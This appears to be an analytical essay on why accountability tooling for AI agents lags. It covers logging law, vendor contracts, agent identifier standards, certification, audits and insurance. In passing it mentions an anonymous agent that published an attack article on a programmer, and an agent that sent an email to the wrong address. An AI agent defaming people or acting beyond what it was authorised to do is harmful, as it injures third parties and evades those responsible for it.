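A legal duty to keep logs prevents companies from keeping none, but they can meet it with logs that are useless to a victim. The AI Act's logging rule, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs for identifying risks and major changes to the system, monitoring it after sale and monitoring its operation. It doesn't list proving a victim's claim as a purpose. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act also doesn't generally specify which data to record. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify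 the people who verified the result.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs fall short of what Article 12 requires. They usually record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from people not exercising oversight. The paper proposes a minimum record of how people and the system worked together. Its reading of the law may be right, but until regulators or courts apply the rule, a company could reasonably believe that a list of tool calls is enough.

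The six-month minimum is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the product liability Directive, a victim has three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company could comply with the AI Act and still delete its logs after seven months, so a victim who sued in the second year would have no logs to request. Companies could avoid much of this problem by keeping just the approvals and message hashes for the full three years.

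Victims can't demand the logs under the AI Act either. Regulators can, and the 2026 amendment lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request information through those regulators. An equality body could use that power to investigate a hiring agent, but only if it chose to take up the case.

### Passing responsibility along

The email may have gone wrong because the developer's model misread the address, the tool supplier's software changed it, or the deployer's employee approved it. Each company has a reason to blame the others. American courts have begun to allow claims against companies other than the deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the supplier of hiring software on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

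How the companies divide the bill depends heavily on their contract. Suppose the deployer pays customers $100,000 for a leak that was the developer's fault, but the contract limits the developer's liability to the past year's fees of $12,000. Even with a perfect log, the deployer can recover no more than $12,000 from the developer. This limit gives the deployer less reason to keep the log and the developer less reason to provide a good one.

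Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81% of sellers of ordinary online software. Only 38% of AI vendors cap the customer's liability, compared with 44% of the other sellers. The figures come from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts.

Mack is also the original source for the finding that 17% of AI contracts warrant that the product will behave as documented, compared with 42% for ordinary online software. The article gives neither the number of AI contracts nor the dates they cover. Even if there were only 30, a gap of 25 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the contracts on TermScout's platform may not be typical. The article also reports, as a separate finding, that 17% of AI contracts promise to comply with all applicable laws.

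The warranty figure suggests that AI vendors promise less about their products than other software companies do, but it doesn't measure how many promise to keep records. A warranty of this kind would cover logging only if the documentation described it. OpenAI's published list of logged events doesn't mention approvals, so a promise to match that list wouldn't oblige OpenAI to record them.

Mack reports that vendors argue strict warranties are hard to honour because AI is probabilistic. That is a fair reason for a developer not to guarantee that an agent will always email the right address. But ordinary software writes the log, so the developer could still guarantee a record of every email's recipient, time and approver.

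European law will push some companies towards such terms. A company that turns a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool can take on the legal duties of a provider. The original developer then has to cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems must also agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need to comply, which should include whatever they need for logging. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking these rules. But the requirement for a written agreement doesn't apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models. If the software that changed the address was a free, open-source connector, this rule wouldn't require its author to help anyone find out why.

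## Tools that need many adopters

Even if that connector's developer wanted to help, their log would be useful only if its identifiers matched those in the deployer's log. Some accountability tools work as soon as one company installs them, while others do little until many companies adopt them.

Chan and colleagues distinguish between agent infrastructure that is useful to a company on its own and infrastructure that others must also adopt. Systems for monitoring an agent and intervening, such as approval gates, help a company even if nobody else has them. So does rollback, which undoes an agent's actions, for instance by restoring files it deleted. Agent identifiers, which websites and other agents can use to check which agent they are dealing with, are useful only if others recognise them. Many tools fall between these extremes because part of what they do depends on other companies.

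| Tool | What a company gets on its own | What depends on others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval gate | A held email and a record of who approved it | Nothing |
| Tamper-evident log | Evidence of its own agent's steps | Someone outside to keep a copy of the latest hash |
| Rollback | Reversal of changes in its own systems | Recall of an email that another provider has delivered |
| Delegation credential | Limits on what an agent can do inside the company | Mail servers, websites and vendors that check it |
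| Agent identifier | Separate entries for each agent in its own logs | Websites and other agents that recognise it |
| Records passed between companies | Nothing | Every company involved in the action |

Other companies may refuse to take part even when a tool works. Chan and colleagues point out that an online shop may resist a rollback system because demand is hard to predict when agents keep cancelling orders. Easy rollback could also make developers and users less careful, since whoever runs the system bears the consequences of their mistakes.

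If needing other adopters holds tools back, identifiers and shared records should lag further behind than approval gates and a company's own logs.

### How adoption stalls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognising agent identifiers costs a website $3,000 a year and would be worth $10,000 a year if every visiting agent carried one. If the benefit is proportional to the share of agents that carry an identifier, the website gains only when that share is above 30%.

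| Share of agents with identifiers | Website's benefit | Gain after cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 | −2 |
| 20% | 2 | −1 |
| 30% | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 |

An agent's operator faces a similar choice. Suppose an identifier costs the operator 2 a year and returns 8 multiplied by the share of websites that recognise it. The operator then gains only if more than 25% of websites recognise it. If 20% of agents carry identifiers and 15% of websites recognise them, each participating website loses 1 and each participating operator loses 0.8, so both sides drop out and adoption falls towards zero. If everybody joined, each website would gain 7 and each operator 6, but no website can make that happen alone, because its own decision barely changes how many agents carry identifiers.

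Websites that expect more operators to adopt identifiers may still delay joining. A website that expects adoption to rise from 20% this year to 50% next year loses 1 by joining now and gains 2 by joining next year, so it does better to wait. If every website waits, operators have no reason to adopt identifiers and the rise never happens.

A complete stall is less likely in practice because real websites differ. A bank that loses a lot to impostors might get a benefit of 40 times the share, so it would join at 7.5%. Each early adopter makes identifiers more useful to operators, so adoption can spread. An outside service that checked identifiers for many websites could also help. If it cut the cost to 0.5 per website, the threshold would fall from 30% to 5%.

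### Coordination and free-riding

A public good benefits people whether or not they contribute to it, which tempts them to free-ride. Suppose 100 websites could report misbehaving agents to a public list. Reporting costs each website 3, and its reports are worth 0.1 to every website, including itself. If all 100 report, each gains 10 and ends up 7 ahead, as with identifiers. But a website that stops reporting saves 3 and loses only 0.1, however many others report.

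*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes two standard games that fit these examples. In a prisoner's dilemma, like the public list, each participant does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, like the identifiers, a participant who expects the others to cooperate does better by cooperating too.

Identifiers therefore need only temporary help to reach the threshold, after which websites and operators have their own reasons to keep using them, while the public list needs payment or enforcement for as long as it runs. One way to reach the threshold is an assurance contract, in which people pledge to contribute only if enough others do, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter. Websites and operators would want to keep such a pledge about identifiers once enough had joined, but those that pledged to report to the list would still want to break their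 pledge.

An accountability tool can face a free-rider problem and then a coordination problem. For example, someone has to write a standard for shared log fields, and competitors can use it without paying for the work. Once the standard exists, each company still has to judge whether enough others will adopt it to make it worth using.

### Incompatible formats and early mistakes

Companies may also develop several incompatible solutions to the coordination problem. Chan and colleagues warn that one developer's identifier system might not recognise a competitor's identifiers. That would make all the identifiers less useful, but it could benefit a dominant firm by shutting out rivals.

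In the website example, suppose one developer supplies 60% of agents and a small competitor supplies 10%. Websites recognise the large developer's format because doing so yields 6 and costs 3. They don't recognise the competitor's separate format, which would cost another 3 and yield only 1. Websites may then block the competitor's agents or slow them down, which would give its customers a reason to switch. With a common format, one check would cover both developers, and each website would gain a net 4 instead of 3. The large developer may still prefer its own format if it would gain more from losing a rival than from better identifiers.

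Reputation can keep customers from leaving in the same way. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's reputation to a restaurant's profile on Yelp, which the restaurant can't transfer to Google. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged large platforms to work with competitors' services, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agent infrastructure.

A poor standard can also survive because everyone already uses it. Suppose a share s of agents carry a better identifier and the rest carry the old one. A website gains 15s from checking the better identifier and 10(1 − s) from checking the old one. If it can check only one, it should switch once more than 40% of agents have switched. If it can check both, but doing so reduces its total gain by 3, it should add the better identifier once more than 20% have switched. Either way, many agents must carry the better identifier before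 most websites have a reason to accept it.

### How slowly internet routing became verifiable

The internet consists of separately run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP itself can't verify these announcements. Chan and colleagues recall that in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally sent out routing information that took YouTube down worldwide.

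The main remedy for false routes is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose core standard dates from 2012, according to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026). Kentik, a network monitoring company, explains that it takes two steps. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record. The record has no effect if no network rejects false routes, and networks that do reject them can't protect addresses that have no record. Websites and agent operators depend on each other in a similar way.

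Signed records took 12 years to cover a majority of routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) dates this to 1 May 2024. By early 2026, 60.3% of routes matched a signed record, 2.0% conflicted with one and 37.7% had none, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, which allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The matching share had risen by about six percentage points in a year. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) gives a figure of 67.43% (1,065,730 of 1,580,470 routes) for 29 June 2026. The 60.3% and 67.43% figures come from different counts, so the gap between them probably overstates growth over those months.

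At the end of 2025, signed records named 52,661 networks as rightful sources of internet addresses, according to figures from RIPE, which allocates them in Europe and the Middle East. Far fewer networks seem to reject false routes. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) cites estimates ranging from several hundred to more than 3,000.

Free-riding could explain this difference. Publishing a record protects the publisher's own addresses, while much of the benefit of rejecting false routes goes to other networks. But rejecting routes is also harder, because an error can cut off legitimate traffic. Counting networks understates progress, since one large carrier protects many smaller customers. Sparkle, a global carrier, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, joining Bell Canada and Deutsche Telekom, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

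Partial adoption gives only partial protection. In one common attack, a hijacker announces a smaller block within somebody else's addresses, because routers prefer the more specific route. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* cites a finding that this attack succeeds 40% of the time even when 60% of networks check routes. Partial adoption also creates a new danger, because a network that rejects the false route may pass traffic to a neighbour that accepted it and sends the traffic to the hijacker, even though the first network's own routing table looks normal.

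Some large groups adopted routing security quickly. Kentik reports that China, previously the largest part of the internet without signed records, published them for the vast majority of its routes within weeks. But in *ru-RPKI-ready*, Gouda, Fontugne and Testart find that adoption is uneven and that important organisations still face significant barriers.

The signed records also verify only where a route starts. A newer kind of record helps networks check the path it takes. The number of networks with one rose more than sixfold in 2025, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) puts the share at only about 0.5%.

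Agent identifiers might spread faster than RPKI did, because most agent protocols are only a few years old, whereas networks had to repair a protocol on which the whole internet already depended. RPKI's 12 years therefore show the risk of adding verification late, but they don't predict how long agent identifiers will take.

### What standards bodies have agreed for agents

The most advanced public work on identifying agents to websites is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In July 2025, it held a session on whether to start a working group, with speakers from organizations including the BBC, Google, OpenAI and Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, according to the summary *webbotauth* (2025). One presentation called for a system that small websites could afford and for no "choke points" controlling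 access, according to the minutes, *Web Bot Auth BOF* (2025).

The group then struggled to decide what to build. After its first formal meeting, it acknowledged in its slides (IETF, *WebBotAuth Charter*) that it had no clear view of the scope. In April 2026, a draft on possible uses (IETF, *webbotauth usecases*, 2026) still reported disagreement. The group's charter (IETF, *Web Bot Auth*) had set the same month as the deadline for submitting finished technical specifications for approval. The group's first version of the signing protocol is dated 1 September.

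*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), by one author from Cloudflare and one from Google, describes a protocol in which an agent signs each web request and gives a web address where the website can find the matching public key. The website can then recognise the same agent service when it returns, even if the service has changed its keys. It can also group log entries by service, which would help an investigator.

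A valid signature shows only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major caution that it doesn't identify the agent's operator, show that the agent is harmless or prove that anyone permitted the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The charter leaves out of scope identifying the person behind an agent, tracking agents' reputations and communication between agents. The protocol leaves delegation to a later specification.

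These limits make the protocol easier to agree on and adopt, but a website would still have to ask the agent service which customer an agent belonged to. A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent service publish its identity, purpose and expected number of requests. It is still an individual draft, not an agreed standard.

OpenAI already signs ChatGPT Agent's requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures in its firewall and bot-management software, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. Meunier and Major also list tools for several programming languages and web servers, but all those listed for the most recent version come from Cloudflare. They acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature.

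Government work is at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards agency, launched its initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible project by NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents.

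More than 600 formal responses followed, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November talk. Galluzzo calls the demonstration project "planned", but the project's own page, the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still describes it as potential and lists its status as "Soliciting Comments".

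Companies and groups responding to NIST broadly agree on how agents should be identified. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security. Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation all wanted agents to have unique, verifiable credentials with limited permissions that can be withdrawn quickly. The consensus was that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but don't fully cover agents. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners also recommends treating each agent as a distinct identity.

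People who agree that agents need identities can still disagree about whose format to use. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. That could be a good design, since websites already rely on domain names, but it would also bring GoDaddy business. Other companies have similar reasons to favour a standard built around what they sell.

### Whether shared tools lag further behind

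The most useful evidence comes from identity tools, which companies can use both alone and with others. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its identity specialists, reports that companies can already handle many uses of agents with existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives each program its own verifiable identity. Consumer agents are harder, according to the post, because a company dealing with somebody else's agent has little control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a human. FIDO, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at ways to tie agents' credentials to their users, but that work is "still in early phases".

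Identity tools therefore lag where they depend on other parties, as the theory predicts. The products described earlier mostly fit this pattern too. OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval by default, while only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index signed its requests to websites.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. A company could store the approver's name or protect its own log from editing without waiting for others. Yet OpenAI's published list of logged events doesn't include approvals, and few of the systems surveyed in *Auditable Agents* protected their records against undetected changes. On the roadmap for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, agent identity has moved ahead of audit trails, even though identity depends more on adoption by others.

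Network effects probably explain much of the delay in linking companies' records, but they can't explain why a company's own log is incomplete. Even for shared tools, their effect is hard to isolate because these tools also tend to be newer and technically harder, and more of their benefit goes to outsiders.

### Whether large platforms can do it alone

A large enough company could get past the adoption threshold without a standards body or a government. In the website example, a developer that supplied 35% of agents could give all of them identifiers. Each website would then gain 0.5 by recognising them, and once the websites did, other operators would gain by joining. A company that relayed traffic for 30% of websites could instead check identifiers on behalf of all those sites, which would be enough because operators need only 25% of websites to check them. OpenAI has begun to do the first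 and Cloudflare the second, though it is unclear how close either is to such a share.

Platforms also have a reason of their own to tie accounts and agents to real people, since this would make fraud with fake accounts harder. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which someone generated music with AI and used fake accounts to stream it, defrauding Spotify of millions of dollars. Platforms could build on logins that people already use, such as a Google account that works on many other websites.

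This is a strong reply to the claim that identifiers will stall, and routing supports it, since large carriers and China made rapid progress possible there. It is a weaker reply to the wider claim that accountability tooling is underbuilt. A platform that wants to keep out fraudsters needs to recognise agents, but it doesn't need to identify an email's sender to a stranger or give its logs to a deployer's investigator. Chan and colleagues also expect smaller companies to struggle against those with large existing networks, even if the smaller companies' tools are better.

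A company that checks identifiers for a large share of websites could gain considerable control over which agents can use the web. It might charge for access or favour its partners' agents. The IETF charter directs the working group to avoid architectural bottlenecks, and the protocol lets any website check signatures itself. Meunier and Major also write that a missing signature is not evidence that a sender is automated or evading anything. Although the protocol does not require agents to have a recognised identity, websites can still block unsigned requests. If most did, agents without such an identity would lose access to much of the web.

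Identifiers also make surveillance easier, because websites that share their logs could track an agent across sites. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity records could help attackers find valuable targets, and that less anonymity could endanger people or discourage whistleblowers. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or role rather than a person. That protects an employee of a large company, but someone who runs a single agent at home may be easy to identify from its key alone.

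Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted agents, and limit how many requests they make, without tying a request to a particular sender. This would address much of the worry about surveillance. But Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an anonymous agent attacked in a published article, could not have used it to find out whose agent it was.

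Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a trusted intermediary holds the operator's identity and reveals it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify customers for criminal investigations. Shambaugh could then have asked one organisation for the operator's name instead of seeking a series of subpoenas. But the intermediary's list of who runs which agents would be valuable to attackers and governments. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions.

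## What buyers and insurers cannot check

Companies' own logs may be incomplete partly because buyers can't tell a good log from a poor one until they need it.

### What a trial reveals

Suppose a company tries two email agents for two weeks, giving each the same 1,000 tasks. One gets 900 right and the other 950. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, so the company knows which agent is more reliable.

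Suppose also that one task in 50,000 leads to a dispute over who approved what. The chance of seeing such a dispute in 1,000 tasks is about 2%. If the company keeps using its chosen agent at the same rate, it will wait almost two years on average for the first dispute. It will then have only one case to judge the log by, and the seller may have changed the product several times in the meantime.

Limited evidence on buyers' priorities also points towards reliability. Gartner's comments on spending and Anthropic's survey of people's concerns about AI both suggest demand for reliability, but neither compares it directly with demand for records. Anthropic also sells AI, and its survey covers general concerns rather than purchasing departments' priorities. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says business buyers are starting to ask how vendors handle security, but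 those questions don't necessarily cover who approved an email.

A buyer who knows what to look for can check quite a lot. It is easy to export a sample log and see whether it has a field for approvals. It is much harder to find out whether the software writes an entry every time, including after a crash or a handover to another agent, or whether an administrator could edit the log unnoticed. A small company may have nobody who knows which questions to ask.

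### When imitations drive out the real thing

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* used second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when only the sellers know their quality. The same could happen to accountability tooling if some sellers offer genuine tools and others offer imitations that do less but look the same in a demonstration.

| | Genuine tooling | Thin imitation |
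| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth to the buyer | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to supply | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Combined gain from a sale | $30,000 | $10,000 |

If half the sellers offer each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, the average product is worth $60,000, so buyers pay at most that. Genuine suppliers would lose $10,000 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realize that only imitations remain and pay at most $20,000. A sale that would have created $30,000 of value is replaced by one that creates $10,000, even though the buyer wanted the better product and would have paid enough for it.

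Genuine suppliers can stay if they make up a large enough share of the market, g, so that

20,000 + 80,000g ≥ 70,000

which means at least 62.5%. Even that may not last. If 80% of sellers were genuine, buyers would pay up to $84,000. At that price an imitator would make $74,000 on each sale and a genuine supplier $14,000, so some genuine suppliers would be tempted to cut corners.

Akerlof discussed guarantees and brand names as remedies when buyers cannot judge quality. A brand works best when customers discover bad products quickly and tell each other. With agent logs, customers may discover a bad one only in a dispute, which companies often settle privately. Buyers may still trust a large software company more than an unknown startup, but that trust would not be evidence that its logs are any better.

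A test could also rescue the market, and it wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose genuine tooling always passes, an imitation passes with probability m, and an imitation that fails still sells for $20,000. If buyers pay $100,000 for anything that passes, an imitator's expected profit is

100,000m + 20,000(1 − m) − 10,000

A genuine supplier makes $30,000. Imitating is more profitable if m is above 0.25, so the test has to catch at least three quarters of imitations. Charging everyone the same fee to take the test doesn't change this comparison.

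### Asking the seller

The remedy that takes the least effort is the Auditability Card, a disclosure form that Nian and colleagues propose. Five of its six questions match the conditions for an audit, such as which actions the system records and what protects the records from editing. The sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. Nian and colleagues give a partly completed card for their own checking layer, Aegis, as an example. They are fairly candid in it, disclosing that Aegis captures only part of the chain of delegation and has no built-in way to recover lost logs.

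A card records only what the seller is willing to put in writing, so a buyer could use it to identify a seller who admits to having no approval field, but not one who lies about it. A seller could also give answers that are true only of its most expensive plan, or of a setting that is off by default. A false answer might give the buyer a legal claim, but only after an incident revealed that the answer was false, and AI vendors' contracts usually cap what the buyer could recover.

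Nian and colleagues also suggest that the software used to build agents could fill in part of the card automatically from its own settings. Those entries would be harder to fake and would show which phases of a run the software is set to log, but not whether the log is complete.

### Paying for a certificate

Certification puts someone other than the seller in charge of checking. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to build insurance, auditing and certification together. Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models run inside many agents.

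AIUC attached the July 2026 text of the standard to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The text separates controls a company "should" have from those it "may" have. *Log model activity*, an unofficial copy of the logging requirement on myctrl.tools, labels these groups "core" and "supplemental".

| What AIUC-1 covers | Status |
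| --- | --- |
| Logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs | Should |
| Tracking of the agent's tool calls | Should |
| Records of who approved changes to the AI system, such as a new model | Should |
| Records of who approved the agent's own actions | May |
| Records of what the agent delegated to other agents | May |
| Tamper-evident logs | May |
| Outside tests for hallucinations, harmful outputs and unauthorised tool calls | At least every three months |
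| Outside tests of whether the logs can explain an incident | Not among the requirements |

A company with a certified email agent should therefore be able to show who approved the agent's latest change of model, but it may not be able to show who approved a particular email the agent sent. Under the standard, outsiders regularly test the agent's behaviour but nobody has to test its records, so the standard repeats the wider imbalance between reliability and accountability.

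In the same filing, AIUC recommends that banks rely on records that include human approvals and the identities and permissions an agent used, yet the standard makes approval records optional. AIUC could reply that the recommendation concerns banks, while the standard also has to suit simple chatbots. The standard seems to be improving, since the copy on myctrl.tools, apparently an earlier version, has no item for approvals or delegation in its logging requirement.

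That copy also lists the evidence an auditor would typically see, mostly screenshots of logging code, settings and sample entries. A screenshot can prove that logging was on when it was taken, but a seller with only a superficial imitation could probably produce one too.

Sellers can also exploit the scheme's structure. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. A vendor could certify its simplest agent and advertise the certificate beside all its agents. The vendor also chooses its auditor from those AIUC has accredited. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it.

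Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost their insurance business money. That holds for losses that lead to claims, but a stranger who can't find out whose agent caused the harm never makes a claim, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on a record that would have shown whose it was. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in the filing and warns that relying on a few certifiers could produce "correlated false confidence".

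### What happens when the audited company pays

Evidence from other kinds of audit, reviewed in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), suggests that these conflicts matter. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

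The randomised trial is the strongest of these because it changed who paid the auditors and compared the results. It covered pollution audits, in which an auditor can measure what comes out of a chimney. An auditor of agent logs has more room for judgement, so leniency is probably easier.

Audits of AI have had similar trouble. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its product. The audit covered the documentation of only one assessment and didn't independently evaluate the company's data or models. Readers of the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring company, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask.

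A buyer learns little from the word "audit" alone. In 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, described AI audits as "poorly defined". The paper drew on interviews with industry leaders and a survey of 152 people in and around the field, only 56 of whom had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that AI auditing was "sort of an aspirational category". AIUC-1 is more specific than most of what existed then, and buyers can at least read its requirements.

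### Staging an incident

A more direct test would be to stage a failure and see whether someone can explain it from the records. One auditor could set up a copy of the company's system with invented customers, make the agent send an email to the wrong address, and write down exactly what happened. A colleague who hasn't seen those notes would then have to establish who authorised the email, what the agent did and whether it broke a rule, using only the records the company normally keeps. The score would be the share of correct answers, perhaps with the time taken.

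Nian and colleagues say that demonstrating a complete audit would require a deployed system with known violations, a full set of evidence and an evaluator. Staging an incident provides known violations, which real incidents rarely do. It could also test tamper protection if someone with administrator access tries to alter the log before a colleague reviews it.

Suppose a thin imitation fails to explain 30% of the kinds of incident that an auditor might stage. An auditor who staged one incident chosen at random would catch it 30% of the time, but one who staged four chosen independently would catch it 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. That is just above the three quarters needed to make imitation unprofitable in the earlier example. If the seller knew the four incidents in advance, it could prepare for them and pass every time.

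Sellers could also turn on detailed logging for the day of the test, then turn it off to save storage. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Unannounced tests using the customer's ordinary settings would make such preparation harder. Auditors would still need to choose the incidents themselves, or the exercise could end up like Pymetrics's.

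Staged incidents needn't cost much more than the testing that some companies already pay for. For AIUC-1, outside testers try at least once a quarter to get agents to take unauthorised actions. Someone else could use the logs to try to reconstruct what the testers did, and the testers could check the result. The main added cost would be the reconstruction. These exercises would provide little evidence about incidents that cross company boundaries unless the other companies agreed to take part.

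### What insurers want to know

Insurers could demand better records on behalf of customers who can't judge them, and could also use those records themselves. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber policies are designed around a specific security event, such as a break-in. But an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. To decide on a claim for the misdirected email, the insurer would want to know whether an attacker had hijacked the agent, an employee had approved the message, or the agent had acted alone within its permissions. A good record might also let the insurer recover the payout from a supplier.

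But a liability insurer shares some of its customer's mixed feelings about logs, because the insurer has to pay if a log proves that the customer was at fault.

Some insurers are avoiding the problem by excluding AI from their policies. The insurance data company Verisk writes standard policy wording that insurers use. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes optional exclusions dated January 2026. They define generative AI as a learning system "with the ability to create content or responses", which would include almost any agent built on a language model. The law firm Fenwick explains that a policy with the exclusion doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury that arises from generative AI. Personal and advertising injury normally includes defamation, so a business whose agent published something like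 the article about Scott Shambaugh could be uninsured.

It is less clear how many insurers will use the exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that filings were increasing, and quoted one expert who anticipated "rapid adoption" in most types of cover. Claims Journal found in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI sets it off. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reported Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI, so it benefits from that concern. These accounts can all be true, because the Verisk forms apply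 to general liability policies, not cyber policies.

Insurance exclusions for AI could discourage companies from keeping clear records of what their agents do. Suppose a company's policy covers employees' mistakes but excludes generative AI. If the log shows that an agent wrote and sent a harmful message, the insurer can refuse to pay. If the agent used an employee's login and the log lists only the employee, the loss looks like an ordinary human error. American insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so the company would have a reason to prefer the vaguer log. This prediction is based only on incentives, and companies may not behave this way. Hiding the agent's role from the insurer could also amount to fraud.

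Companies can also buy insurance specifically for AI. Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as sellers of policies for problems such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what ElevenLabs's voice agents do when customers use them. Hinton reports that most companies have not bought a policy specifically for AI.

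### Pricing without a claims history

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are. Suppose it has insured 100 similar agents for a year and received no claims. With 95% confidence, it can rule out only claim rates above about 3% a year. If a typical claim costs $500,000, the expected yearly loss per agent could be anywhere from almost nothing to $15,000. If ten insurers with the same experience pooled their data, the upper limit would fall to about 0.3% a year, or $1,500 per agent.

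That calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. If all 1,000 run on the same model, one flaw could cause hundreds of claims in a week, and a year with few claims would reveal little about how likely that is. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of shared failure. AIUC suggests that banks and their regulators track how many institutions depend on the same model or platform.

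Insurers have little data for pricing the risks of AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes pricing agents from records of their actions, sets loss sizes by scenario because "systematic agent-insurance claim histories do not yet exist". The paper uses figures from cyber insurance and software failures to check that its losses are realistic, but not to estimate how often agents fail. A study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits doesn't fill the gap, because companies that deploy AI barely appear in it, according to Sellers's *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (2026).

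Sharing incident reports would help only if companies described incidents the same way. AIUC proposes common categories for incidents and near misses, covering the source of the failure (such as the model, a tool or human oversight), the harm, how long detection took and which control limited the loss. To choose between "tool" and "human oversight" for the misdirected email, the company would need to know whether the address changed before or after the employee approved it. If its log didn't show this, the company would have to guess, and its guess would go into the shared data. Insurers with more data than their rivals may also prefer not to share it, and AIUC acknowledges that any sharing would need confidentiality safeguards.

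### Whether better records lower premiums

Insurers also face a version of the lemons problem, called adverse selection, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses among the obstacles to insuring agents. Suppose half of all deployers are careful, with expected losses of $4,000 a year, and half are careless, with expected losses of $20,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $12,000 to break even. If careful deployers will pay only $6,000 for cover, they stay uninsured, and the premium for the remaining careless ones rises to at least $20,000. Records that proved a deployer was careful would let an insurer offer it cover for, say, $5,000.

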